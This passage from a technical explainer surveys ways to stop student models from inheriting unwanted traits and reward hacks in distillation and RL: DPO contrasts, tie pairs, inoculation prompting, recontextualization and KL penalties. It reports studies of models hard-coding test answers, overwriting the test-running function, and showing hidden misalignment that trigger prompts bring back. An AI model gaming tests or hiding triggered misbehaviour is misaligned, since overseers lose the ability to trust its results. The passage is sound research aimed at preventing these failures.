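A method that contrasts the coding teacher's successes with its failures should cancel the push towards the stock phrase. The usual method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It takes a better output $y^+$ and a worse output $y^-$ for the same prompt, along with a frozen copy of the student, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

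Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the student stays to the frozen copy. Before the first step the bracket is zero, and the push on a trait's logit works out as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(P(z=1 \mid \text{pass}) - P(z=1 \mid \text{fail})\big).$$

For the phrase, the difference is $0.70 - 0.70 = 0$. For edge-case checks it is $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$, and for heavy comments it is $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. As with the mean-reward baseline, subtracting cancels the phrase, which is a teacher habit, but not heavy comments, which are the linked trait.

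*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave early support for using failures. It compared training methods on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Methods that lowered the probability of bad answers, or trained on the student's own fresh answers, generally beat methods that only raised the probability of good ones. The advantage mattered most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers.

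Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to distilled reasoning in *Harnessing Negative Signals*. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,000 correct reasoning traces, then trained it on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect ones. It averaged 49.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for a model trained only on the correct traces. But training often collapsed when the learning rate was too high. The probabilities of correct and incorrect traces fell together, along with accuracy, probably because the two kinds of trace share so much text.

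Their solution was to give incorrect traces a smaller weight, $\alpha$, than correct ones. In the switch model this brings back some of the copying. Leaving aside the paper's adjustment for length, the push on the phrase becomes

$$(0.7 - 0.1) - \alpha(0.7 - 0.1) = 0.6(1-\alpha),$$

so with $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the push from the successes survives.

A weak student may need imitation before it can learn from the contrast between correct and incorrect outputs. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reused outputs that a teacher had generated during its RL training. DPO on these outputs improved strong students, but weaker ones collapsed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the collapse to the very low probability that these students give even to correct outputs. They therefore used SFT first, on problems the teacher had always solved, then DPO on problems it had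 solved only sometimes. On average, this matched ordinary distillation from the finished teacher and needed no new teacher outputs.

The SFT stage has a drawback that accuracy scores don't show. If it raises the student's use of the phrase to 0.70, the later contrast between successes and failures neither raises nor lowers that rate. So although the contrast can avoid adding a habit, the student keeps the one it learned during SFT.

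DPO can also exaggerate a trait that differs within the pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers used DPO to train a Llama model on pairs of answers that differed in their number of bold section headings. The model learned to write more sections, even when both answers in a pair had fewer than the researchers wanted. Heavy commenting is slightly more common in the coding teacher's successes than in its failures, so DPO could in principle make the student comment more than its teacher does.

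### Pairs that differ in one feature

A passing program and a failing one usually differ in many ways, but a developer can build *counterfactual pairs* by changing a single feature of one output. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains a reward model on two kinds of pair. In the first kind, a language model has changed something that affects an answer's quality, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind is labeled "tie" and teaches the reward model to ignore superficial differences. To make a tie, the method pairs two answers to one question with a different, unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so neither should score higher for having bullet points.

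Such pairs are easier to check in code because tests can confirm the labels. A program should be preferred to a copy without its empty-list check and rated equal to a copy without its comments.

A tie works differently from an ordinary preference. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the model's scores for the two outputs. A common loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

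which has slope $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The slope is zero when $\Delta = 0$, so a tie gives comments no push at the start of training. It pulls the model back only once other pairs have led it to favour comments.

This delay matters because preference training can learn a superficial feature immediately. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes two ways a model can learn such a feature. If the preferred answers have more of the feature on average, the model learns it from the first step. If the feature is correlated with a causal one, it takes some of the causal feature's weight. As a remedy, the paper relabels ties so that the answer with the opposite style wins, and weights them to cancel the average difference in style. If 60% of the pairs are ordinary preferences and 40% are relabelled ties, each tie gets a weight of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. This can fail if style works differently in multiple-choice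 and free-text answers, because a single weight cancels only the average over both formats.

In one experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), superficial features predicted the preferred answer during training but not in a clean test. Accuracy on that test was 71.0% without ties and 77.1% with 100 ties. Choosing the 100 ties with the paper's selection method raised it to 80.2%, a level that took 300 ties without selection. Using all available ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the superficial features helped predict the preferred answer there.

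Counterfactual pairs work only for features that somebody has thought of and can edit. If a love of owls never appears in the text, there is nothing to edit. Edits can also change more than intended. For example, Reber and colleagues' rewriting model also corrected typos. The causal-rubric method includes ties partly because of this problem.

### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompts used in training but not the outputs. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes that instruction when people use the model.

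In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, so the two traits always occurred together. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the prompt determined which trait the model left out.

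Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The same explanation applies in the switch model, because the student's rate depends on the prompt. If an instruction raises the student's use of the stock phrase from 0.1 to 0.7 during training, the student already matches the teacher and the copying term is zero. If the student uses the phrase every time, the term becomes $0.66 \times (0.7 - 1) = -0.198$.

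In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacks. They fine-tuned a Qwen base model on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When they added a request for such programs to the training prompts, the resulting models hacked less on new problems and wrote more correct solutions than models trained with unchanged prompts. The method also worked on restaurant reviews, where any mention of ambiance predicted a high rating in the training data but a low one in the test data. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue.

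The more strongly an instruction elicited a trait before training, the better it usually suppressed the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But elicitation doesn't fully explain the effect, because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model hack, yet they still reduced hacking after training. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, just changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to elicit harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused them.

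Inoculation can weaken the wanted trait as well. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it learned to write in capital letters less well, though a Qwen model didn't have this problem. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that a model may show the wanted trait only when the training instruction is present. Varying the instruction's wording between examples helped the wanted trait appear without the instruction, but also brought back more of the unwanted trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that training the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer makes inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly.

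### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait without showing it by default. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. In the answer format used for those examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But with the same instruction at test time, nearly all answers gave the name Hitler. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates.

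The source of the training outputs also affected how often the model was misaligned. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on obviously false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the training instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. Similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B didn't show this benefit when it was the model being trained.

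Other work found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented word to mark the unwanted behaviour. Telling the model that it was in a "sandbox" raised its misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.38 on familiar kinds of question. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought a trait back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state in training. Similarity of wording was a weaker predictor, so a developer can't find all the triggers by searching for paraphrases.

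A small amount of clean data makes inoculation more reliable. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which only 5% of the examples were clean, meaning they showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the rest. In six combinations of model and traits, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples while inoculating everything helped less, so the varied prompts also contributed. Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one did much more harm than inoculating a clean one, so a developer should treat an example as clean only when certain that it is.

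In RL, inoculation has mainly limited the side effects of hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned in other situations, and that an instruction presenting the hacks as acceptable prevented this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never hacked. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

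Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's outputs then described hacking favourably, even when users challenged that view. After RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculating instruction. A model's statements about a trait are therefore a poor guide to how later training will generalise.

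### Writing under a strict prompt and training under a permissive one

In *recontextualization*, a model writes outputs under a prompt that discourages the unwanted trait, then trains on them under a prompt that permits the trait. This reverses the 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote honest code under a prompt that encouraged hacking, then hacked more after training on that code without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues propose a similar scheme for RL, in which the model answers the ordinary prompt but trains on its answer under a prompt that requests the misbehaviour.

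Suppose the student special-cases the tests in 50% of its programs under the permissive prompt and 10% under the strict one, and that special-cased programs pass 90% of the time and others 30%. If the student both writes and trains under the permissive prompt, the push towards special-casing is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. If it writes under the strict prompt instead, the programs pass at a rate of 0.36, and imitating the passing ones under the permissive prompt gives

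$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.36 \times (0.1 - 0.5) = 0.054 - 0.144 = -0.09.$$

So the student becomes less likely to hack even when the prompt permits it. Much of that benefit depends on the copying term, which disappears if the RL algorithm subtracts the average reward. Without that term, the push is +0.054, which is still towards the hack but weaker than 0.15.

Recontextualization also makes training off-policy, because the outputs come from a different prompt than the one used in the update. It needs a strict prompt that changes what the model writes. If the model hacks just as often under both prompts, the strict prompt's outputs provide no better behavior to train on.

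### Keeping the student close to its starting point

A developer who doesn't know which traits to expect can limit how much the student changes overall. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for the KL divergence between the original model's token probabilities and the student's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data and then falls gradually to zero.

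Tests of the penalty used five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each student learned from correct maths solutions written by a copy of the same model that had a favourite animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the student's probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, and the penalty reduced the rise to 0.85. Maths accuracy improved by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing the early layers gave less consistent results.

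The penalty had some drawbacks that the averages don't show. Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in maths with the penalty and 34.8 without it. In Gemma-3-4B, the animal's probability still rose by 4.14 points with the penalty, compared with 13.32 without it. Applying the penalty only late in training worked worse than applying it early.

The switch model doesn't explain why the penalty should spare the useful skill. With a constant penalty of strength $\lambda$, the student's best rate for a trait is

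$$\frac{p_T + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $p_T$ is the rate in the training outputs and $p_0$ is the student's original rate. With $\lambda = 1$, the stock phrase ends at $(0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.40$ and edge-case checks at $(0.82 + 0.20)/2 = 0.51$. The penalty holds back both traits by half.

One possible reason the results are better in practice is that the animal never appears in the solutions. The preference reaches the student only through shared weights, whereas learning maths directly improves its predictions of the text. But the penalty also reduced the spread of a visible trait when the training solutions were in French and the developers wanted answers in English, so the order in which a student learns things may also matter. When Yanagisawa and colleagues relaxed a constant penalty step by step, maths accuracy recovered before the unwanted trait did.

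A developer who knows the trait can use a narrower penalty. Liu and colleagues compare the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers with and without a prompt that elicits the trait. The difference defines a direction, and training penalises the student only when it moves too far in that direction. In their test, a misaligned teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the penalty reduced misaligned responses in the student from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

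This requires a prompt that brings out the trait, so it can't protect against a trait nobody suspects. A single direction may also miss part of a complex trait, as the experiment with a randomly generated neural network showed. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a related method suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the misalignment later returned, apparently through other pathways in the network.

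### Reward hacks need a better reward

None of these remedies removes the incentive for a hack that causes the measured reward. Contrasting passing and failing programs favours special-casing as well as edge-case checks, because both help programs pass the tests. In a counterfactual pair, removing the special case lowers the test score, so the hacked program counts as the better one. Inoculation may stop a student from showing a hack it has imitated, but further RL under the ordinary prompt would reward the hack again. A closeness penalty only lowers the net reward for the hack.

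The developer has to change what earns the reward, for instance by adding hidden tests or penalising detected hacks.

One team compared several remedies in RL experiments with Qwen3-4B, which could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without any remedy, the model did this in about 79% of its answers. Inoculation led to little hacking in some runs and almost complete hacking in others. When the team knew exactly which answers were hacks and penalised them, hacking stayed near zero. When the team instead left those answers out of training, hacking rose to 0.9% and unsuccessful attempts to hack kept increasing.

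An imperfect correction may not be enough. In one version, the detector was right 90% of the time. A hack that it caught received 0.5 points for correct formatting, and one that it missed received the full 3.5. A hack therefore earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest program that failed. Hacking took over in one of the runs. A larger penalty that gave detected hacks −0.5 would have reduced the average to −0.10, but it would also have punished honest programs more severely whenever the detector was wrong.

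### An experiment with the coding model

An experiment based on the coding example could test all four views. It requires the original teacher and a second teacher that includes the stock phrase in only 10% of its programs but otherwise behaves the same. Copies of one student then train in four ways. The first three rows of the table give the expected rates after a full fit, and the last row gives the expected push at the first step, in units of $\beta/2$.

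| Training | Stock phrase | Edge-case checks | Heavy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher's passing programs | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Equal mixture of both teachers' passing programs | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Student's own passing programs, three rounds | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| First teacher's passing against failing programs | 0 | +0.64 | +0.16 |

Each condition needs several runs, because a habit can drift by chance in any one of them. The experiment should also test the student on new kinds of problems, such as functions that handle dates, rather than only count checks.

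If students of the first teacher handle these new problems much better than before training, that is evidence against the view that imitation copies only what successful outputs look like. They might instead write many more checks but do no better on the new problems, despite varied training data and enough capacity. That would be evidence against the view that students learn the teacher's method by imitation.

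To test whether a student takes on its teacher's traits even when the outputs don't show them, the developer can delete the phrase from both teachers' programs before training the students on them. If it does, students that share the teachers' starting weights should still use the phrase more after learning from the first teacher than from the second. Finding no difference over repeated runs would be evidence against this, at least for this kind of trait.

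The condition where students learn from their own successes is the main test of the view that reward selects causes. If the phrase rises well above 0.10 in most runs, something other than its effect on reward is spreading it. A rise in comments to 0.27 would count only against the stronger claim that reward-based training selects only causes. If that happens, adding pairs of programs that differ only in their comments, labelled as ties, should keep commenting closer to 0.10 while checks continue to spread.
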